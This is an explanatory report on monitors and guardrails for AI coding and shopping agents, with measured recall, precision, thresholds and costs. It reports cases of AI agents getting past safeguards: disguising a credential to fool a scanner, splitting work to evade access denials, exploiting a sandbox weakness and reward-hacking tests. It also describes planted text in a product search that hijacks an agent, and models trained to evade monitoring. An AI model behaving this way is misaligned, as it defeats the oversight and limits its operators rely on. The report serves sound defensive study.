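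Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the company counts those blocks as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which someone had refused or later flagged the action, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

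In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the judge treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's prompt, but every fix did more harm than good. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

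OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects of an action. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved themselves, though tired users may have approved some that deserved a refusal.

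Auto-review judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, where Codex can run commands with limited access to files and the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. Toyoda and colleagues measured the same limit on coverage.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems and read the code behind safeguards, so mistakes could be serious. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole session, including instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules.

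The monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends. It assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate suspicious cases. The review is fast enough to limit further damage, but too slow to stop an action like the refund in run A. OpenAI says a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

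In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps that each looked harmless, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI changed the wording, such incidents became less common but did not stop.

These figures don't show the monitor's recall, because nobody knows how many sessions were truly unsafe. Suppose 400 of the alerts were correct and came from real work. Recall would be 80% if agents had misbehaved that seriously in 500 sessions, but only 5% if they had in 8,000, and the published counts fit both cases. The counts don't give precision either, because they don't include how many alerts turned out to be correct.

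OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported, as well as others they had not. But the cases people notice are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret, because an agent that was scheming would try to hide it.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure the miss rate on real sessions with confidence. If one in 100,000 unflagged sessions contained a missed case, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

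### Judging a sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one session, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

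A monitor that checks one action at a time may find nothing wrong in such a session. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat the original behaviour in the replays.

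The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process on the machine that it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A reviewer who rates the outcome could call this minor, but the command could have destroyed hours of work if it had run.

### Changing and conflicting instructions

A customer might ask when a parcel will arrive and then decide to cancel the order. A monitor that checks the run against only the first message would flag the cancellation, so monitors have to update their description of the task after each new user message.

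However, planted text can look like the user changing their mind. In a test run that Chennabasappa and colleagues publish, a user asks an agent to buy Halloween costumes and other items. A product search returns the words "I want to start over", followed by a request to list saved apartments. The agent takes this as a new request from the user and obeys. All six judges whose verdicts appear with the run flagged it, although the smallest did so for the wrong reason, objecting to a harmless product search. A monitor should update the task only when the application confirms that a message came from the user.

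When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's monitor may treat the first agent's instructions as the user's own. Anthropic therefore also runs its judge before the handover, while the user's real request is still available for comparison.

Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's staff told the long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly. A monitor that checked this only against the project's instructions would have found that the model followed them.

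The builder has to write down which source takes precedence. For the shop, the system prompt could come first, then the customer, with retrieved documents treated only as information. An old help page that allows refunds of up to $100 would then not override the $50 limit. If two parts of the system prompt contradict each other, the monitor should hold the action and refer it to staff, because the shop should choose between its own rules.

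### Harmful tasks that the agent follows faithfully

The prompt for AlignmentCheck describes the user's message as the "original, legitimate objective", and Auto-review approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asks for them. Both choices reduce false alarms when the user has good intentions, but in run E they would favour the manager who ordered the false denial about the heater.

Even if a ban on false safety statements took priority over the manager's instructions, the judge would need to see the test report, because the draft looks like an ordinary reply to anyone who doesn't know that the heater can catch fire.

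## When the written reasoning is missing or misleading

In run E, a monitor with the full record can read the manager's order and the test report, but it can't always read the agent's reasons. A reasoning trace may be empty or leave out whatever led the agent to act, and a guardrail that relies on the trace then has little to judge.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer or action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the behaviour they care about. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as dependent on both how capable the monitor is and what the agent writes.

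A trace can be incomplete and still useful. Suppose the customer in run A had written angrily, and the agent would not have paid a polite customer. The trace contains only the mistaken exception for undisputed orders and doesn't mention the tone, so it isn't a faithful account of why the agent paid. But a monitor that reads "There's no dispute, so I can refund $80 without approval" can still predict an unapproved refund and hold the payment. The same trace wouldn't help a monitor that checks whether the agent treats angry and polite customers equally.

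Researchers can estimate how often traces leave out an influence by adding and removing it. Suppose the shop runs its agent 100 times on an angry message and 100 times on a polite one that asks the same question. The agent pays an unapproved refund in 30 of the angry runs and 12 of the polite ones. Apart from chance variation, the anger must have mattered in at least 18 of the 30:

minimum influence = (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 0.60

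If the agent gives the customer's anger as a reason in 6 of the 30 traces (20%), the score is 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33. The score is capped at 1, and a score of 1 means the agent mentions the influence at least as often as it must have mattered. The method can't identify the 18 runs in which the anger must have mattered, because any one of the 30 refunds might have happened anyway.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test a common argument for trusting traces. A model that can answer without reasoning may write a trace that only justifies a decision it has already made, but according to the argument, the important factors have to appear in the text when the model needs the reasoning.

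One study looked at answers that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning. In a difficult thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct answers in this group, and another clinical attribute affected at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never mentioned either influence. For example, a model might need to write out a conversion of the laboratory values, but then take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it.

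Sex is a legitimate clue in diagnosing thyroid disease, so the experiment doesn't show how often traces leave out the reasons for misconduct. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more dependable when the behaviour requires long reasoning, but an unapproved refund can result from one mistaken sentence.

### The March 2025 study

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) compared a monitor that could read an agent's reasoning with one that couldn't. The agent was an OpenAI model still in training, rewarded for making software pass automatic tests. It had learned two tricks: ending the program before all the tests ran, and making the tests skip themselves.

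Both monitors were copies of GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Both read the agent's tool calls and outputs, and one also read its reasoning. The researchers checked the flags against a text search for the two tricks:

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Tool calls, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

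The precision figures are hard to interpret because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, but the text search recognised only two kinds. A correct flag for any other kind therefore counted as an error. The recall figures are also limited, since they cover only tricks the researchers already knew about.

A text search would also have been a better guardrail against these two tricks than either monitor. But someone had to know about the tricks before searching for them, and the monitor that read the reasoning detected the skipped tests before the researchers did. It also flagged cheats that worked only on particular problems, such as reading the expected answers from the test files.

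According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising a model during training for unwelcome thoughts can teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's December 2025 study covered many more kinds of behaviour, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
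- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

The main measure is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

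A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. The measure ignores the base rate, so when unsafe runs are rare, a monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms.

Bürger and colleagues object to how intervention tests measure false positives. A hint may influence a model that ends up choosing a different answer, so researchers can't safely label that run "not influenced" and count a flag on it as false. Chance can also distort the scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a precaution against this in the public version of these tests, which uses 30 responses sampled with the change and 30 without it. The developers used some responses to choose problems on which the change had an effect and others to calculate the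 score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems where luck had exaggerated the effect.

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with only actions and replies. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Results were much worse on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. This matters for a shop because a tendency to please customers is a likely cause of unapproved refunds.

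OpenAI also found that a smaller model set to reason at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and the small loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol served as the monitor for both models, and OpenAI varied what it could read:

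| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and replies | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra more often writing little or no reasoning, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared on several tests. That comparison probably understates the decline a customer would notice, because at the medium effort setting Astra writes much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

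Length didn't explain everything. In one set of health questions, the researchers added the patient's opinion to the prompt. This shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final replies acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have missed evidence in the replies that customers see.

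The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take people around 31 minutes, while Sol managed the same rate only on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If the result holds up, Astra needs to reason in writing on fewer tasks, so a monitor can rely less on having written reasoning to check.

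In separate tests, OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, and Astra did this better than Sol. OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that Astra was more likely to respect safety and security limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less could also receive fewer flags without behaving better. If future models become harder to monitor by a similar amount, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

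### When the reasoning and the reply disagree

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and its answer differ in safety. They gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from public collections of harmful requests, attacks and real conversations. Two LLM judges scored every reasoning trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on each of 20 safety principles. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and called a trace or answer unsafe if its average reached 4 on any principle.

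A "leak" is unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. In one example, a user asks how to poison someone's food. The model considers doses and ways to hide the taste, then refuses and suggests calling emergency services. An "escape" is safe-looking reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. When another user asks for recipes that might exist in the video game Half-Life 2, the model plans harmless-sounding categories of items, but its answer includes instructions for making real bombs.

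These five models include the highest and lowest rates of each mismatch:

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The leak rates are far below the 25.2% that Yun and colleagues found for a small model on StrongREJECT. Li and colleagues counted only severe cases, and most of their prompts led to little or no harmful text. Two of the 15 models also served as the judges, so they scored their own output. The researchers found that, on 80 samples, the judges agreed with three people at least as well as those people agreed with each other.

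These percentages are shares of all prompts, but a builder who plans to monitor only the reasoning needs to know what share of unsafe answers would get through. The paper's averages give a lower bound. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each answer's highest score on any principle averaged 1.74. Every answer scores at least 1 and an unsafe one at least 4, so at most (1.74 − 1) / 3, or about 25%, of the answers were unsafe. Escapes made up 1.69% of all answers, and therefore at least about 7% of the unsafe ones. By the same calculation, at least a fifth of DeepMath-Zero-7B's unsafe traces ended in a safe answer.

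A guardrail that reads only one part of the output handles the two mismatches in opposite ways:

| Mismatch | Guardrail reads only the reasoning | Guardrail reads only the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Flags the run, and may stop a model that was about to refuse | Passes the run, and leaves harmful text in the log or on the user's screen |
| Escape | Passes the run, and the harmful reply goes out | Flags the reply |

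Neither mismatch proves that the reasoning was unfaithful. In a leak, the model may have considered the harmful plan and then rejected it. In an escape, the trace may be an accurate outline whose dangerous details first appear in the answer. The builder still has to check both the trace and the answer, and for an agent, the tool calls too.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text. A guardrail can read them with a linear probe, a small classifier that works on one layer of these numbers. A builder trains it in four steps:

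1. Collect examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.
2. Feed each example through the model and save the activations from one layer, perhaps averaged over a reasoning step. This gives a list of numbers, **h**.
3. Find a list of weights, **w**, and a constant, *b*, that make the probability below high for unsafe examples and low for safe ones.
4. Choose the layer and the alarm threshold on a second set of examples, and test the probe on a third.

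*p*(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

For example, suppose **h** has only two numbers, (1.2, 0.4), the weights are (2, −1) and *b* is −0.5. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes little compute because the model has already produced the activations.

The builder needs access to those numbers while the model runs, which is possible with an open model on the builder's own computers. With a commercial model, the supplier would usually have to run the probe. The builder also needs a new probe for each new model, because the same position in the list can mean something else in a different model. A probe returns only a number, so a reviewer has no quotation to check.

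Probes can do well on unsafe content if the question is simple, as they did when sorting the sentences in *HarmThoughts* into harmful and safe.

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model depends on its written reasoning, using a method related to a probe but simpler. They gave Qwen3-4B pairs of similar requests to a music assistant, one safe and one unsafe, and subtracted the average activations for the safe requests from those for the unsafe ones to get a "safety direction". The cosine between this direction and the activations at each reasoning step measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on unsafe requests.

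The researchers then inserted flawed steps halfway through the traces. When these steps affected the model's answers, the internal signal shifted and stayed shifted for several steps. Otherwise, the shift was small and soon faded, which suggests that the model was largely ignoring the text. A builder could use this difference to decide how far to trust a trace, but the experiment doesn't provide detection or false alarm rates, and it covers only one small model and playlist requests.

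*Chain of Risk* includes a guardrail that acts on activations directly. For each safety principle, it stores the average activations for safe and unsafe examples. If a new prompt's activations are closer to the unsafe average, the guardrail shifts them towards the safe one before the model starts writing. The table shows the number of unsafe traces and answers on about 2,000 new prompts:

| Model | Unsafe traces, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after |
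|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |

The DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests, while the MiMo model lost more. After the intervention, MiMo gave 161 unsafe answers but wrote only 54 unsafe reasoning traces, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered safe. The reasoning improved much more than the answers did, so monitoring only the reasoning would have overstated the benefit.

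This guardrail checks the activations once, while the model reads the prompt. It couldn't react to run A, where the prompt is harmless and the error comes later.

A probe for departures from the task would need different training data. The shop would have to collect activations from runs where the agent kept to the request and the $50 rule, and from similar runs where it didn't. Both groups should include refunds of the same sizes and customers with the same complaints. Otherwise the probe might learn to recognise refunds in general and flag the ones that staff had approved.

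### What a builder can check without activations

Most developers use a model through its provider's API, which gives them no access to activations and often only a summary of the reasoning. They can still check what the agent does. For example, they can check its refunds against a written rule, even if the reasoning trace is empty.

If a monitor relies on the trace, its builder should count an empty trace as missing evidence, not as a clean result. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unsafe runs that have a trace and none of those that don't. If 10% of unsafe runs have no trace, its recall is 81%. If 40% have none, recall falls to 54%, even though the monitor still catches 90% of the unsafe runs that have a trace. The shop could apply a stricter check to every run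 that calls the refund tool and has no trace.

The shop can also run the experiment with angry and polite messages, using a dummy refund tool, to find out whether tone affects refunds. The result depends only on the agent's actions, not on what it writes about its reasons.

Customers can set how much some models reason. A higher setting costs more and takes longer, but it may give a monitor more to read if the supplier provides the reasoning text. Customers can also switch to a smaller model that reasons at greater length.

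Finally, the builder can ask the agent about a finished run, for example whether it did anything that needed approval. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, such questions made models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned only briefly. They helped less when the monitor could read only the answers and not the new reasoning behind them, so a builder who can't read the reasoning should expect less benefit. The shop could use the answers to choose runs for review, but not as proof that staff approved a refund.

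## Setting thresholds, testing the guardrail and acting on flags

A flag can hold a payment, interrupt a staff member or end a run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right. When unsafe runs are rare, even a good monitor's flags are mostly wrong.

### Precision when unsafe runs are rare

Let *N* be the number of runs, *b* the base rate, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The monitor flags *rbN* of the unsafe runs and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of the safe ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

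precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 runs are unsafe, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 unsafe runs and 9,999 safe ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, so precision is 0.9%. The monitor in the earlier table of 1,000 runs had lower recall and ten times the false positive rate, but its precision was 47% because one run in ten was unsafe.

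Better recall hardly improves precision at this base rate. A monitor that caught all 100 unsafe runs would still have a precision of about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%.

This problem doesn't show up in test sets with many unsafe cases, such as *TRACE*. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for it in *StepShield*. Their LLM judge caught 95.4% of runs in which a coding agent did something harmful outside its task, and flagged 5.6% of clean runs. They calculate that if 8.1% of runs were unsafe, 60% of the judge's flags would be correct. If one run in 10,000 were unsafe, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. The 60% is also uncertain, because the false positive rate comes from only 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would change the 60% to between about 76% and 42%.

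Nobody knows the right base rate for most applications. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, a figure for malicious user requests, as an acknowledged stand-in for how often models misbehave. A builder should calculate precision for several plausible base rates and replace them with a measured one later.

### Choosing a threshold

A builder can start with the reviewers' available time when setting a monitor's threshold. At five minutes each, 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours to review. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% report burnout, and real attacks get lost among false alarms. Adding staff may not solve this, because judging a flag often requires knowing the business as well as knowing how to sort alerts.

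If the shop has 10,000 runs a day and one person who can review 20 flags, the false positive rate has to stay below about 0.2%. The shop can set the threshold on known safe runs, as DreamGuard does. But if the monitor flags two of 1,000 safe runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 70 false alarms a day.

A more cautious method chooses the threshold so that even a pessimistic estimate of the false alarm rate stays under the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested this on solutions to maths problems from two models, one of which solved 90% of them and the other 26%. The method kept false alarms under the limit for both. It also detected wrong answers earlier than more complicated methods that train several extra statistical models. The false alarm rate is guaranteed to stay under the limit only while new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold,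 so it could exceed the limit if, for example, a storm delays many parcels.

The builder also has to choose the monitor that makes the best use of the reviewers' time, which may not be the most expensive one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task they failed. For the same number of human reviews, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best LLM judge. However, the classifiers need labelled runs from a similar application, which a new shop may not have.

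### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can recheck the runs that the first one flagged. If it has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, it flags 81 of the 90 unsafe runs and about 200 of the 9,999 safe ones. Precision rises to 81 in 281, or 29%, and the review time falls to about 23 hours. But the two monitors together miss 19 unsafe runs, up from 10 with the first monitor alone.

The same result follows from odds. Before any check, the odds that a run is unsafe are 1 to 9,999. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false positive rate:

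(1 / 9,999) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.02) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 to 1 are a probability of about 29%.

This works only if the second monitor is as accurate on the first one's false alarms as on other safe runs. It often won't be, because those 9,999 runs are the safe ones that look most unsafe. They might be large refunds that staff approved by phone, so that the approval doesn't appear in the records either monitor reads. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 30% of them, about 3,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 2.6%. So the builder has to measure the second monitor's false positive rate on runs that the first has flagged.

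Using a different language model doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

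effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because the formula's result can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for any panel in which every pair of judges has the same positive correlation.

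Kohli's test concerns language, not safety, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the warning probably applies to safety judges too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying architecture. A second judge from the same company is therefore a poor choice for a second opinion.

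A second monitor is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. When an LLM judge flags a refund at the shop, ordinary software can look up whether staff approved it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a probe on a model's activations and a separate guard model worked better together than either alone.

The builder also has to decide which of the first monitor's verdicts are final. In one system that Felicia and colleagues tested, 847 text patterns checked each step first. A confident verdict of safe or unsafe was final, and only the uncertain steps went to an LLM judge. This combination caught 75.9% of the unsafe runs and flagged 44.4% of the clean ones, which was much worse than the judge alone. The patterns often matched harmless code, and the judge could not overrule them.

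Anthropic lets the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode clear an action or pass it on, but not block it. The model gives a one-word answer under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons about it before deciding:

| | Ordinary actions flagged | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted these extra misses to interrupt users less often. A shop that holds only large refunds might prefer to send every first-stage flag to a person.

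### Snowflake's detector

In October 2026, Snowflake described a two-stage detector for dangerous activity by agents. A light model screens each run and clears the ones that look harmless. A stronger reasoning model then examines the rest with added context, such as the employee's role and the work they are authorised to do. Both stages return a decision, supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

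In another account, Snowflake reports a review of 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's own data:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Precision was at least 3.4%, and it would be 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections. Most of the authorised work was security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which use many of the same commands as an attack. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorised the work.

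Snowflake produced these figures for its own product and doesn't present them as a measure of accuracy in live use. They don't measure recall, because the review covered only sessions the detector selected and so left out everything it missed. Snowflake designed this version of the detector mainly to catch people who misuse agents, although in some confirmed cases an agent had gone beyond a request.

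Snowflake also ran the detector on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff. It flagged three people, one of them correctly, because an agent had ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace. In a separate trial, staff whose job is to attack systems produced about 6,000 sessions. The detector at first found risky activity by every one of them, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. The trial shows that context can remove false alarms, but not whether the detector would notice an authorised tester who went too far.

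As an extra check, three reasoning models reviewed every run, including those the detector had cleared, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. This could reveal problems the detector missed, but Snowflake does not report a count. If all three models missed the same problem, they would agree and no person would review the run.

The detector now processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags under 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36, which a small team could review.

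### The cost of checking everything

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guard models that check prompts and replies for help with, among other things, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later cut the extra computing these models need from 23.7% to about 1%. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

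Most of the saving in computing comes from cheaper screening. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate checks on prompts and replies with one guard model that reads both together. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more. They then put a smaller model in front of it, at about a third of the cost, and sent on only about 10% of the traffic. With the cost of the larger model as 1, the average cost of a check is:

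1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The smaller model accounts for about 77% of this compute, so making the larger one more efficient would save little. The final version therefore screens with a linear probe, and the whole system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single guard model.

The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model, so a builder can't assume it applies to other models. The same guard model would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model. These guard models would also let run A through, because they check only for hazardous content.

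### Choosing a response

A monitor's precision determines which responses make sense. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *H* the harm that acting on it prevents, and *C* the cost of acting on a safe run. Acting is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If holding a safe refund costs the shop $3 in staff time and an unapproved refund costs it $80, holding flagged refunds saves money only when *p* is above 3 / 83, or 3.6%. In the million-run example, the single monitor is below this threshold at 0.9%, while the pair with independent errors is well above it at 29%. If a flag could prevent a fire, a much lower precision would be enough.

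The five usual responses suit different cases:

| Response | Harm | Reversibility | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Small | Staff can undo the action later | None |
| Ask the user | Falls on the user, who can judge it | Hard to undo | Until the user answers |
| Pause for staff | Falls on the business or other people | Hard to undo | Minutes or hours |
| Block the action and let the agent continue | Serious, and a safer route exists | Hard to undo | Usually one more attempt |
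| Stop the run | Serious, and the agent keeps trying or may be under an attacker's control | Further steps could do lasting damage | The rest of the task |

Asking the user works badly when the questions are frequent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a vendor's study of its own product, and the testers may have cared less about a test environment than about their own code. But real users also grant 97% of approval requests, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People seem to pay more attention to rare questions about meaningful decisions.

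In run A, the user is the customer who would receive the $80, so asking them would be pointless. The right response is to pause and ask a member of staff.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the company's agent software pauses for human approval. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. The application saves the state of the run, then resumes the same run from that state once a person approves or rejects the request, possibly hours later. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tools that have side effects, because its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and its output checks only for the last.

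A blocking check can fail if it finishes too late. By default, OpenAI's input guardrails start at the same time as the agent to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail flags the input. For an agent that can issue refunds, the developer should change this setting so that the check finishes before the agent starts.

Blocking one action is often better than stopping the run. If every false alarm ended the session, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors would wrongly end about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. These limits reduce the agent's chances to find a way around the guardrail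 by trying again.

A guardrail can fail too, for example when the judge times out or returns an unreadable verdict. OpenAI recommends refusing sensitive actions if the review is unavailable. The shop could then hold refunds but still let the agent answer questions about parcels.

### A check just before the reply

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a guard model in *AgentDoG 1.5* that reads the whole run just before the agent's final reply. If it judges the run unsafe, the reply isn't sent. They chose this point because checking dozens of tool calls would slow the agent down, and because most agent software lets developers add a check there.

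They tested the guard model only on harms that the final reply can still prevent, such as revealing hidden instructions. From one set of attacks, CIK-Bench, they kept just 35 cases, because many of the others did their damage earlier in the run. The table shows how many unsafe replies still went out:

| Test | No guardrail | AgentDoG 1.5, four billion parameters | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
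| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

The comparison doesn't include how many safe replies each guard model blocked, so a guard model that blocked everything would score zero in every row.

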